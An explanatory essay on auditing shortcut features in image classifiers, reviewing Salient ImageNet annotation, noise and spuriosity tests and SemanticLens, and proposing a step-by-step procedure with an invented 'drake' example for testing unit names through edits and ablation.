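*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* added 3,840 pairs, of which 468 (12%) were spurious. For all 1,000 classes, it reports 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs. These totals differ by two from the sum of the separate counts, a negligible amount. At least one unit was spurious in 357 classes, and all five units were spurious in 15 classes.

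For the first audit, Singla and Feizi chose classes on which two networks were especially accurate or inaccurate, so its percentages are not estimates for ImageNet as a whole. The extension removed this problem by covering every class.

Examining only five units per class probably left many spurious features undetected. In the first audit, spurious features were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked units than among the top three, so examining the sixth and seventh would probably have revealed more. The 643 classes in which workers found no spurious features may therefore still have some.

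### Whether the heatmaps keep the same focus

Because five photographs are a small sample, Singla and Feizi checked whether each unit's focus stayed the same in other photographs. They took the class's 65 training images that activated the unit most, about 5% of the class. They showed workers the five of these with the highest activations and the five with the lowest, all with heatmaps, and asked whether the focus was the same. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers said it was.

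The extension used a harder test on all 5,000 pairs. Workers saw three panels with a total of 15 images drawn from the top 260, or 20% of the class. They also marked any heatmap that looked different from at least three others in its panel. The unit's focus stayed consistent enough to pass for 96.48% of the core pairs but only 86.83% of the spurious ones. The paper describes the passing rule once as a majority of the five workers and once as at least four of them, so it's unclear how strict the test was.

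Spurious features may have failed more often because they are rarer in the photographs. Nearly every picture of a drake shows part of a drake, but suppose only 150 of 1,300 show reeds. For a unit that detects reeds, the pictures with reeds would run out well before image 260, and the heatmap would then highlight something else. The difference therefore doesn't mean that workers initially misjudged 13% of the spurious features, but it is a reason for auditors to be more careful about applying a spurious label to photographs that no one has checked.

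The check resembles a precision test, except that workers aren't given a name to test. They compare heatmaps on images that all come from one class and activate the unit fairly strongly. If water and reeds always appear together, the heatmap can cover both in every photograph, and the unit will pass without anyone knowing which one activates it. Workers also don't see photographs of water that leave the unit inactive, or photographs from other classes that activate it, so the pair could pass even if a name failed on both. Adding some panels that mix heatmaps from two units would show how often workers answer "same" when the focus has changed.

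### Adding noise to the highlighted region

To find out whether classifiers use the features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted part of each photograph and measured the loss of accuracy:

x′ = x + σ · z · m

Here x is the photograph, z is random noise, and m is the heatmap on a scale from 0 to 1, so the noise is strongest where the unit responds most. The constant σ sets the overall strength of the noise. It is usually 0.25, and people can still recognize the content at that level. The researchers used noise instead of black patches because ordinary classifiers have not learned from images with black patches.

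An ordinary ResNet-50 recognized 95.4% of the drakes. Adding noise to any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any one of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. These drops are much better evidence of a shortcut than the workers' votes, and measuring them didn't require anyone to name the water.

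Other spurious features had little effect on accuracy. The top-ranked unit for "bullet train" was spurious, but adding noise to its region lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, or one photograph in 65. Another unit was spurious for both the red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, and the hippopotamus. Adding noise to its region lowered accuracy by 3 points for the merganser and 28 for the hippopotamus. An auditor who reported every spurious feature as a shortcut would be wrong about some of them, even if the workers had made no mistakes.

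Singla and Feizi found 34 classes in which some spurious feature caused a loss at least 20 points larger than some core feature did. This comparison is lenient because it can set a class's most important spurious feature against its least important core feature. For example, a bird class could be among the 34 because the bird's feet hardly matter, even if its head matters greatly.

They also compared the average effect on four ordinary classifiers of adding noise to core and spurious regions. The losses were similar, so they concluded that the classifiers do not distinguish between the two kinds of region.

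*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* identifies several problems with that comparison. The core and spurious tests used different photographs, the heatmaps for spurious features were less reliable, and the two kinds of region could overlap. Its revised test uses the same photographs for both measurements. It enlarges the core region by about 30 pixels in each direction, then adds noise either inside the enlarged region or everywhere else.

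Since some classifiers cope with noise better than others, the paper also calculates a score called relative core sensitivity:

RCS = (A_outside − A_inside) / [2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)]

A_outside is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, A_inside is the accuracy with noise inside it, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest possible difference between the two accuracies given that average. A higher score means the classifier depends more on the object than on its surroundings.

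| Classifier | No noise | Noise outside core region | Noise inside core region | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 81.4% | 0.47 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.2% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 0.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 0.27 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |

In all 42 classifiers tested, noise on the object hurt performance more than noise on its surroundings. The earlier conclusion that classifiers don't distinguish between core and spurious regions therefore depended on how the first test worked. The new test also has weaknesses. Its enlarged core region can include background close to the object, and it adds noise to everything outside that region, so it doesn't measure the effect of the particular features that workers labelled spurious. It is better for comparing classifiers, but an auditor who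 wants to know how water affects the classification of drakes still needs something like the first test.

The researchers also looked for the effect of spurious features without adding noise, by comparing photographs that the annotated network had wrongly assigned to a class with those it had assigned correctly. In 84 of 324 classes, the wrongly assigned photographs activated the spurious units more and the core units less, as we would expect if spurious features cause mistakes. In one example, the network misclassified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern reversed, and the spurious features helped. For example, a flame helped the network recognize a matchstick that was mostly outside the picture.

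### Whether the results carry over to other classifiers

The workers annotated features from only one network, a robust ResNet-50, and an auditor will usually want to know about a different one. That network may not be typical, since adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38 in the revised noise test. An ordinary ResNet could therefore rely less on the spurious features that the annotated network uses.

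*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* gives the effect of noise on individual spurious regions for four other classifiers. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for five of its examples:

| Class | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead turtle | 74 | 35 | 54 | 31 |
| Three-toed sloth | 65 | 25 | 68 | 5 |
| Mountain tent | 48 | 11 | 75 | 20 |
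| Police van | 45 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Bee | 40 | 15 | 37 | 3 |

The losses vary greatly between classifiers, and general sensitivity to noise can't explain all the variation. CLIP lost more than ResNet-50 on the sloth and the tent, but far less on the police van. A spurious feature found in one network is therefore worth testing in another, but the finding isn't evidence that the other network uses it.

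Wang and colleagues argue for more similarity between classifiers, on the basis of a test that uses unaltered photographs. They object that noise takes images outside the range of ordinary photographs, that the results depend on its strength, and that some classifiers learned to cope with noise during training. Instead, they sort the photographs of each class by how strongly they activate its spurious units:

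spuriosity(x) = average over spurious units of [ (a(x) − μ) / σ ]

Here a(x) is a unit's activation on photograph x, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation over the class. A high value means the photograph probably contains the class's spurious features. For otters, the top photographs show water, and the bottom ones show otters on land.

The researchers then compared a classifier's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs of each class, and called the difference the spurious gap. For the 357 classes with a spurious feature, all 89 classifiers did worse on the lowest-ranked photographs, typically by 10 to 30 points. Classes with a large gap in one classifier tended to have a large gap in others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of classifiers. Wang and colleagues conclude that training data influence these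 biases far more than network design does.

The correlation may also arise because otters on land are harder to recognize for reasons unrelated to water, such as an unusual pose or a smaller animal. All classifiers would then do worse on them, and the classifiers' gaps would be correlated even if none used water. A mistaken vote could have the same effect. If workers labelled a unit spurious but it responds partly to the otter's head, the photographs that activate it least will tend to be those in which the head is hard to see.

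A second experiment gives more direct evidence that classifiers share these features. Wang and colleagues altered the regions highlighted for all 5,000 pairs by removing colour, blurring detail or rotating small patches. The resulting accuracy losses in a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer had a correlation of 0.72. This figure includes the core pairs, which are far more numerous, so the correlation for spurious features alone could differ.

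They also retrained only the last layer of five classifiers on the 100 training photographs per class with the lowest spuriosity. The gap fell by 10 to 20 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random photographs didn't close the gap. This shows that the sorting finds photographs that are useful for training, but not whether they are useful because the cue is missing. They stopped training as soon as the gap fell below 5%, so the small final gap is partly a result of the stopping rule.

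In 15.7% of the classes, the average classifier did better without the spurious features. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54 points lower for the photographs with the highest spuriosity than for those with the lowest, because many of the former show a whole car, which belongs to another class. In the five classes with the largest drops of this kind, 80% of the highest-spuriosity photographs contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-spuriosity ones. An auditor who sees only that spurious features barely raise accuracy, or lower it, might conclude that the classifier ignores them, when they may be pushing it towards another label.

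The same approach can work on other datasets without adversarial training from scratch. Wang and colleagues kept the units of the robust network and trained only a new last layer. On Waterbirds, a dataset built to link birds to backgrounds, they found units that respond to the background. On a dataset of celebrity faces, they found units for hair colour that focus on the face. The top photographs for these units showed mostly people of one race. They report this as a racial bias, but the top and bottom photographs alone don't show that skin colour causes mistakes. To test this, an auditor would have to compare accuracy for people with the same hair colour and different skin colours.

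### Starting from a list of names

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe an audit that uses names from the start and needs no crowd workers. The method crops each unit's top photographs to the relevant region and averages their CLIP representations. It then compares this average with short texts describing features the auditor considers valid or spurious. For the ImageNet class "ox", the valid features included curved horns and a wide muzzle. A separate calculation estimates how much each unit contributes to the classifier's answer.

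Some units important for "ox" matched none of the texts, so the researchers looked at the units' top photographs and named what they saw: an Indian person, palm trees and watermarks. Finding these cues still depended on people naming pictures, though the program had reduced how many units they had to inspect.

Dreyer and colleagues then tested some of the names on new images. They generated ox-free pictures of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, and compared the classifier's "ox" scores for them with its scores for real photographs of oxen. With one cue per picture, the real ox scored higher in more than 98% of the possible pairings of a photograph with a generated picture. With all three cues together, this fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the classifier's five most likely answers for over half of the generated pictures.

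None of these cues is enough by itself to make the classifier predict "ox", but together they have a considerable effect. The object-or-background vote can't provide this kind of evidence, because the researchers needed names to generate the pictures. But the pictures don't show how much the cues matter when an ox is present. To find out, an auditor could remove the palm trees from real photographs of oxen and see how far the score falls.

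In each of 26 other classes, some of the important units matched spurious or background features better than the valid features listed for that class. Examples include snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". These results depend on CLIP's matching and on the lists, so each match is a possible shortcut that still needs testing.

In the paper's user study, more than 218 crowd workers looked at sets of top images and judged how clear they were, how similar two sets were, and whether one set showed several different things. The paper's automatic scores for these three properties had correlations above 0.74 with the workers' judgements, so an auditor could use the scores to find units whose pictures are easy to interpret. The study didn't check the names given to the units.

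In a skin cancer classifier, Dreyer and colleagues identified units that responded to rulers, plasters, reddish skin and similar cues, and removed 40 of the 512 units in the last hidden layer. The classifier became slightly more accurate on clean images, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still lowered its accuracy by more than 20%. Only retraining on images with artificially added cues greatly reduced the effect. Even if the removed units were named correctly, the classifier could evidently still use the same cues without them.

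## Carrying out an audit that tests its names

Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 units from a skin cancer classifier, and it could still use the cues those units responded to. An audit therefore has to test separately whether a name fits a unit and whether the model's answers depend on the named thing. The following procedure does both:

1. Select units by their effect on the class, because a name for a unit that the classifier barely uses says little about its answers.
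2. Show annotators photographs from several activation levels, including weak ones, because the strongest photographs may share something that the rest lack. Add synthetic images only if the photographs seem to have nothing in common, because on average they add little.
3. Have several people name the unit independently and let them answer "unclear", because people who must write a name will invent one.
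4. Test each name on new images, because the annotators chose it to fit the old ones.
5. Add or remove the named thing in photographs without changing the object, because this shows whether the class score depends on it.
6. Silence the unit and repeat the edits, to find out whether the effect passes through that unit.
7. Report the names that failed and the units nobody could name, because readers need them to judge the names that passed.

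An invented example, unit 212 in the last hidden layer of a classifier, shows how the steps work for the class "drake".

### Selecting the units

Silencing a unit means replacing its activation with a fixed value, often zero, and running the rest of the network as usual. The auditor should measure the effect on each class separately. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy but significantly lowers its accuracy on some classes.

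*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports the effect of removing units from one 512-unit layer of a network that recognizes scenes. With four units removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most important units removed, it fell to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, yet accuracy over all classes fell by less than one point. Removing the 492 units that mattered least to a class lowered accuracy on that class by only 3.6 points on average. For a network like this one, naming about 20 units per class would cover most of what matters in that layer.

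Silencing units one at a time can miss some that matter. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways. If three units all respond to water, silencing one may change little. The auditor should therefore also silence groups of units that respond to similar images, and compare the result with silencing random groups of the same size, as the survey recommends.

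In the example, silencing unit 212 lowers the average score for "drake" by 2.5 points and its lead over the next class by 2 points. Only six other units have a larger effect on the lead, so the auditor decides to name unit 212.

### Collecting the names

The case for showing several activation levels rests partly on people's poor scores with less extreme images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, add a reason that concerns the network itself. They silenced each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured the change in accuracy and in loss, a measure of error, on each of 50,000 photographs. They then calculated how much of a unit's total effect came from the photographs that activated it most:

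| Photographs, ranked by activation | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 photographs matters about nine times as much as an average one, but they are so few that together they account for almost none of the unit's effect. One unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An annotator who saw only its top photographs would have had no reason to mention dogs.

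For unit 212, five annotators each see nine of the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, nine from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation, and nine photographs of drakes that barely activate it. Working alone, they write "water", "pond", "water", "waves" and "unclear". Under a rule set beforehand, the auditor counts "pond" as "water" and tests "water", but keeps "waves" as a rival name.

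### What 24 correct answers out of 30 show

A second group of thirty people, who haven't seen the annotators' photographs, each get the word "water" and a different pair of new photographs. They choose the photograph they expect to activate the unit more. All the photographs show drakes, so looking for a duck doesn't help them choose. The group chooses correctly in 24 of 30 trials (80%).

With so few trials, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates:

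[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.8, n is the number of trials, 30, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 63% to 90%, all of it above 50%, so the group did better than guessing. The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If three people had answered ten trials each, one person's misunderstanding could have spoiled a third of the data, and the interval would be too narrow.

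But people might beat 50% without the name, for example by choosing the more striking photograph. A control group therefore sees the same pairs with no name. Barez and colleagues call the difference between two such groups explanation utility:

utility = P(correct | with explanation) − P(correct | without explanation)

If the control group is right in 17 of 30 trials, or 57%, the utility of "water" is 23 percentage points. This difference is more uncertain than either group's rate because it combines the uncertainty in both. If the groups are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 44 points, so the name might not have helped. With the same rates and 120 trials per group, the interval would be about 12 to 34 points, which would be good evidence that the name helps.

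The groups must differ only in whether they see the name. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), a study of explanations for AI predictions, the control condition left out both the prediction and the explanation, so comparisons with it measured the combined help from the two. Similarly, if only the group given the name saw reference photographs, the auditor couldn't tell how much the name had contributed. A third group could see a name taken from another unit, to check whether seeing just any name makes people look more carefully.

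Even a high utility doesn't prove that the name is right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations to predict the decisions of a simulated AI, and some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Participants' self-ratings matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so asking people how well they understood can't replace testing them.

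The mistakes may suggest a better name. In five of the six wrong answers about unit 212, people chose a drake on a smooth pond over a drake on land beside rippled sand. This supports the annotator who wrote "waves", so "ripples" becomes the rival name.

### Changing the cue and keeping the object

The next step is to edit photographs. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, did this for a model that detects tennis rackets. When they hid the people in photographs that showed both a racket and a person, the model's prediction changed 63% of the time. For one photograph, the model missed the racket when the person was removed and still reported a racket when only the racket was removed, although a heatmap could have led a viewer to conclude that the model ignored the person.

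They also compared unedited photographs. The model detected 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in those without. This comparison avoids editing flaws, but rackets without people, like otters on land, may be harder to recognize for other reasons. Edited and unedited photographs have different weaknesses, so an auditor should use both where possible.

For a single photograph, the effect of the cue is

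Δ = z(x) − z(x without the cue)

where z is the score for the class. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use this definition and exclude pairs in which the edit failed, left conspicuous flaws or substantially changed anything else. An auditor should do the same, but the person who checks the edits shouldn't know the scores. Wang and Lu also kept only pairs with an effect above a threshold, because they wanted to trace how cues spread through a network. An auditor who did this would overestimate how much the model relies on the cue.

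For unit 212, the auditor edits 60 photographs of drakes on rippled water. The unit's activation shows whether the name fits, and the score for "drake" shows whether the model uses the cue. The table gives two invented sets of average changes, one that would confirm "water" and one that would replace it with "ripples":

| Edit, with the bird unchanged | Activation, "water" confirmed | Score, "water" confirmed | Activation, "ripples" replaces it | Score, "ripples" replaces it |
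|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond repainted with similar ripples | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Pond replaced by a lawn | −3.2 | −2.7 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Ripples smoothed, water kept | −0.2 | −0.3 | −3.0 | −2.4 |
| Pond replaced by rippled sand | −3.1 | −2.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The first row shows, for comparison, how much the editing itself matters. The second row can't distinguish between the two names, because a lawn has neither water nor ripples. An auditor who stopped there would report "water" in both cases. The last two rows can distinguish between them, because each edit removes either the water or the ripples and keeps the other.

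Suppose the audit finds the second set of changes, so the name becomes "ripples". A new group is given that name and new pairs, and is right in 27 of 30 trials, with an interval of about 74% to 97%. This overlaps widely with the interval for "water", so the edits are the main reason to choose "ripples".

The auditor should also add ripples to photographs of other birds, to see whether they raise the score for "drake". *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) shows that four ImageNet models assigned photographs to a class when the photographs contained the spurious feature but not the object, such as a water jet for "fireboat" or graffiti for "freight car". A cue can also lower a score, which a test for rising scores alone would miss. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that a cat means there is no tie.

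Some programs search for any edit that changes the model's answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows two results of such a search for a model that recognizes smiling. One edit changed the person's mouth, and the other made a watermark more opaque, which hints that the model uses the watermark as a shortcut. These searches can suggest cues to test, but tiny pixel changes that reveal nothing about what the model relies on can also change its answer, so the auditor still has to edit only the suspected cue.

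### Silencing the unit

The edits show that the model uses ripples, but the effect could pass through many units. To find out how much passes through unit 212, the auditor silences it in both the original and the edited photographs, measures the effect of smoothing the ripples again, and calculates

share through the unit = 1 − Δ_silenced / Δ

Because the unit is in the last hidden layer, the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. The unit's weight for "drake" is 0.5, and smoothing the ripples lowers its activation by 3, so the score falls by 1.5 points. The full effect was 2.4 points, so 0.9 points remain when the unit is set to zero, and 62.5% of the effect passes through the unit. Fixing the unit at any other value would give the same result here, since the value cancels out when we subtract one score from the other.

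When a unit is in an earlier layer, changing it affects later units in complicated ways, so the auditor has to run the network again, and the value at which the unit is fixed matters. Setting it to zero may create a pattern of activity that photographs never produce in the network. Wang and Lu avoid this by copying in the same network's activity on the edited photograph. For a single unit, this is its activation on the picture without ripples.

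The two tests can have four outcomes:

| Changing the cue | Silencing the unit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Score changes | Effect of the cue shrinks | The model relies on the cue, at least partly through this unit. |
| Score changes | Effect of the cue stays the same | The model relies on the cue, but through other units. |
| Score hardly changes | Score falls | The unit matters to the class for some reason other than the named thing. |
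| Score hardly changes | Score hardly changes | The name may fit the unit, but there is no evidence of a shortcut. |

If the cue acts through other units, the shortcut is real, and an auditor who looked only at the silenced unit would wrongly dismiss it. This could easily happen, because a cue's influence spreads as the network processes an image. Wang and Lu replaced the activity at the cue's position, layer by layer, with activity from a picture without the cue. In early layers this reversed most of the cue's effect. In 86% to 93% of the image pairs, it no longer did so after a certain layer, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. They replaced positions rather than individual units, and their main tests used datasets built to contain shortcuts, but the results show that a small change deep in a network can miss a cue that the model still uses.

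When silencing the unit lowers the score but changing the cue doesn't, the annotators should look at the photographs again. The unit may respond to two things, only one of which affects the class. For example, a unit that responds to both ripples and green feathers could support "drake" through the feathers.

An accurately named unit may also have no effect on the answer. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained some skin cancer classifiers on images in which an artificial microscope border marked some melanomas, and others on images without the border. The border left traces in the early layers of both kinds of model because it was in the test images. The models trained without it filtered it out in later layers. Linear probes, small classifiers used to detect a concept from a layer's activity, still gave the border up to 12% of the total importance when it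 often appeared with melanoma in the test images. The auditor should therefore avoid test sets in which the cue always accompanies the class. *Representation Is Not Reliance* also reports that patterns linked to a shortcut remain distinguishable inside a model trained without the shortcut.

There is similar reason for caution with language models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used explanations written by GPT-4 to choose which units to alter. On most tasks, this changed the model's behaviour about as much as altering randomly chosen units did. Altering a single unit did not change the behaviour on any task tested. In image classifiers, effects may be concentrated in fewer units, as in the ski resort example, but an auditor has to measure this for each model.

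### Reporting failures, and signs of a weak audit

Suppose the auditor selects 20 units for "drake". Eight names pass the tests, five fail, and seven units remain unclear. The report should give all three numbers, along with the share of the class score that comes from the eight units whose names passed. If that share is 40%, most of the score is still unexplained, however convincing the eight names are. Rane and colleagues' method gives a comparable figure, the share of a layer's variation that none of the supplied concepts explains.

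Barez and colleagues list carefully selected examples, unreported failures and missing baselines among the common faults of interpretability research. In an audit that names units, a reader can look for these signs of weakness:

- The report shows only the top images for each unit, so nobody can tell whether the name fits the rest.
- One annotator wrote each name, so an idiosyncratic reading looks the same as an obvious one.
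- People tested the names, but there was no control group without them, so common sense may explain the scores.
- Nobody changed the cue or silenced the unit, so the claim that the model relies on the cue is a guess.

The lack of an intervention is the most serious of these for a claim about shortcuts. An audit with only one annotator can still establish that a model uses ripples if its edits are careful, but no audit can establish this without edits, even with 50 annotators.

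### What the tests cost

Singla and Feizi paid 10 cents per judgement. At that rate, 120 trials in each of two groups cost $24 per name. Testing 20 units would cost $480 for one class and $480,000 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. That is more than most auditors could afford, so they need to save the full procedure for the classes and units that matter most.

An auditor can save money by editing the named thing out of a handful of photographs before paying for the second group. If the unit's activation barely changes, the auditor can reject the name at once. The auditor can also ask whether photographs show the named thing instead of running a forced-choice task. With the sampling method of Oikarinen and colleagues, this costs much less, but it measures how well the name fits the unit, not how much the name helps people.

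*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) suggests splitting the work. People check only the images that strongly activate the unit, to estimate the precision, and a program generates pictures of the named thing to estimate the recall. (The paper uses the two terms the other way round.) This saves people a lot of checking, because most photographs in a dataset don't show the named thing, but the recall estimate then depends on the image generator.

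Programs can also do some of the repeated testing. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that proposes features a model may rely on, tests them and revises its proposals when the results don't fit. On 130 models built to depend on known features, the agent did better when it reviewed its own findings. An auditor could use such an agent to list candidate features and have people judge only those that would change a decision.

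### When a coarse label is enough

The auditor doesn't need to name units if the suspected cues are objects already outlined in the dataset. The auditor can remove each object in turn and rank the objects by how often the prediction changes, as Plumb and colleagues did. A person then only has to decide whether each strong pattern is spurious or valid. This method can't reveal cues that nobody outlined, such as ripples or soft lighting, and naming units is most useful for finding those.

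A vote that a feature lies outside the object, as in *Salient ImageNet*, is enough to decide which classes need a closer look, and it may be enough to choose a remedy. For example, if the remedy is to collect more photographs of drakes on land, it hardly matters whether the unit responds to water, ripples or reeds, because most of the new photographs will lack all three.

The narrower name matters for predicting where the classifier will fail. An auditor who reports "water" would expect the classifier to recognize drakes equally well on calm and choppy lakes. If the cue is ripples, the classifier will miss drakes on calm lakes, and collecting more photographs of ducks on rippled ponds would make the problem worse.
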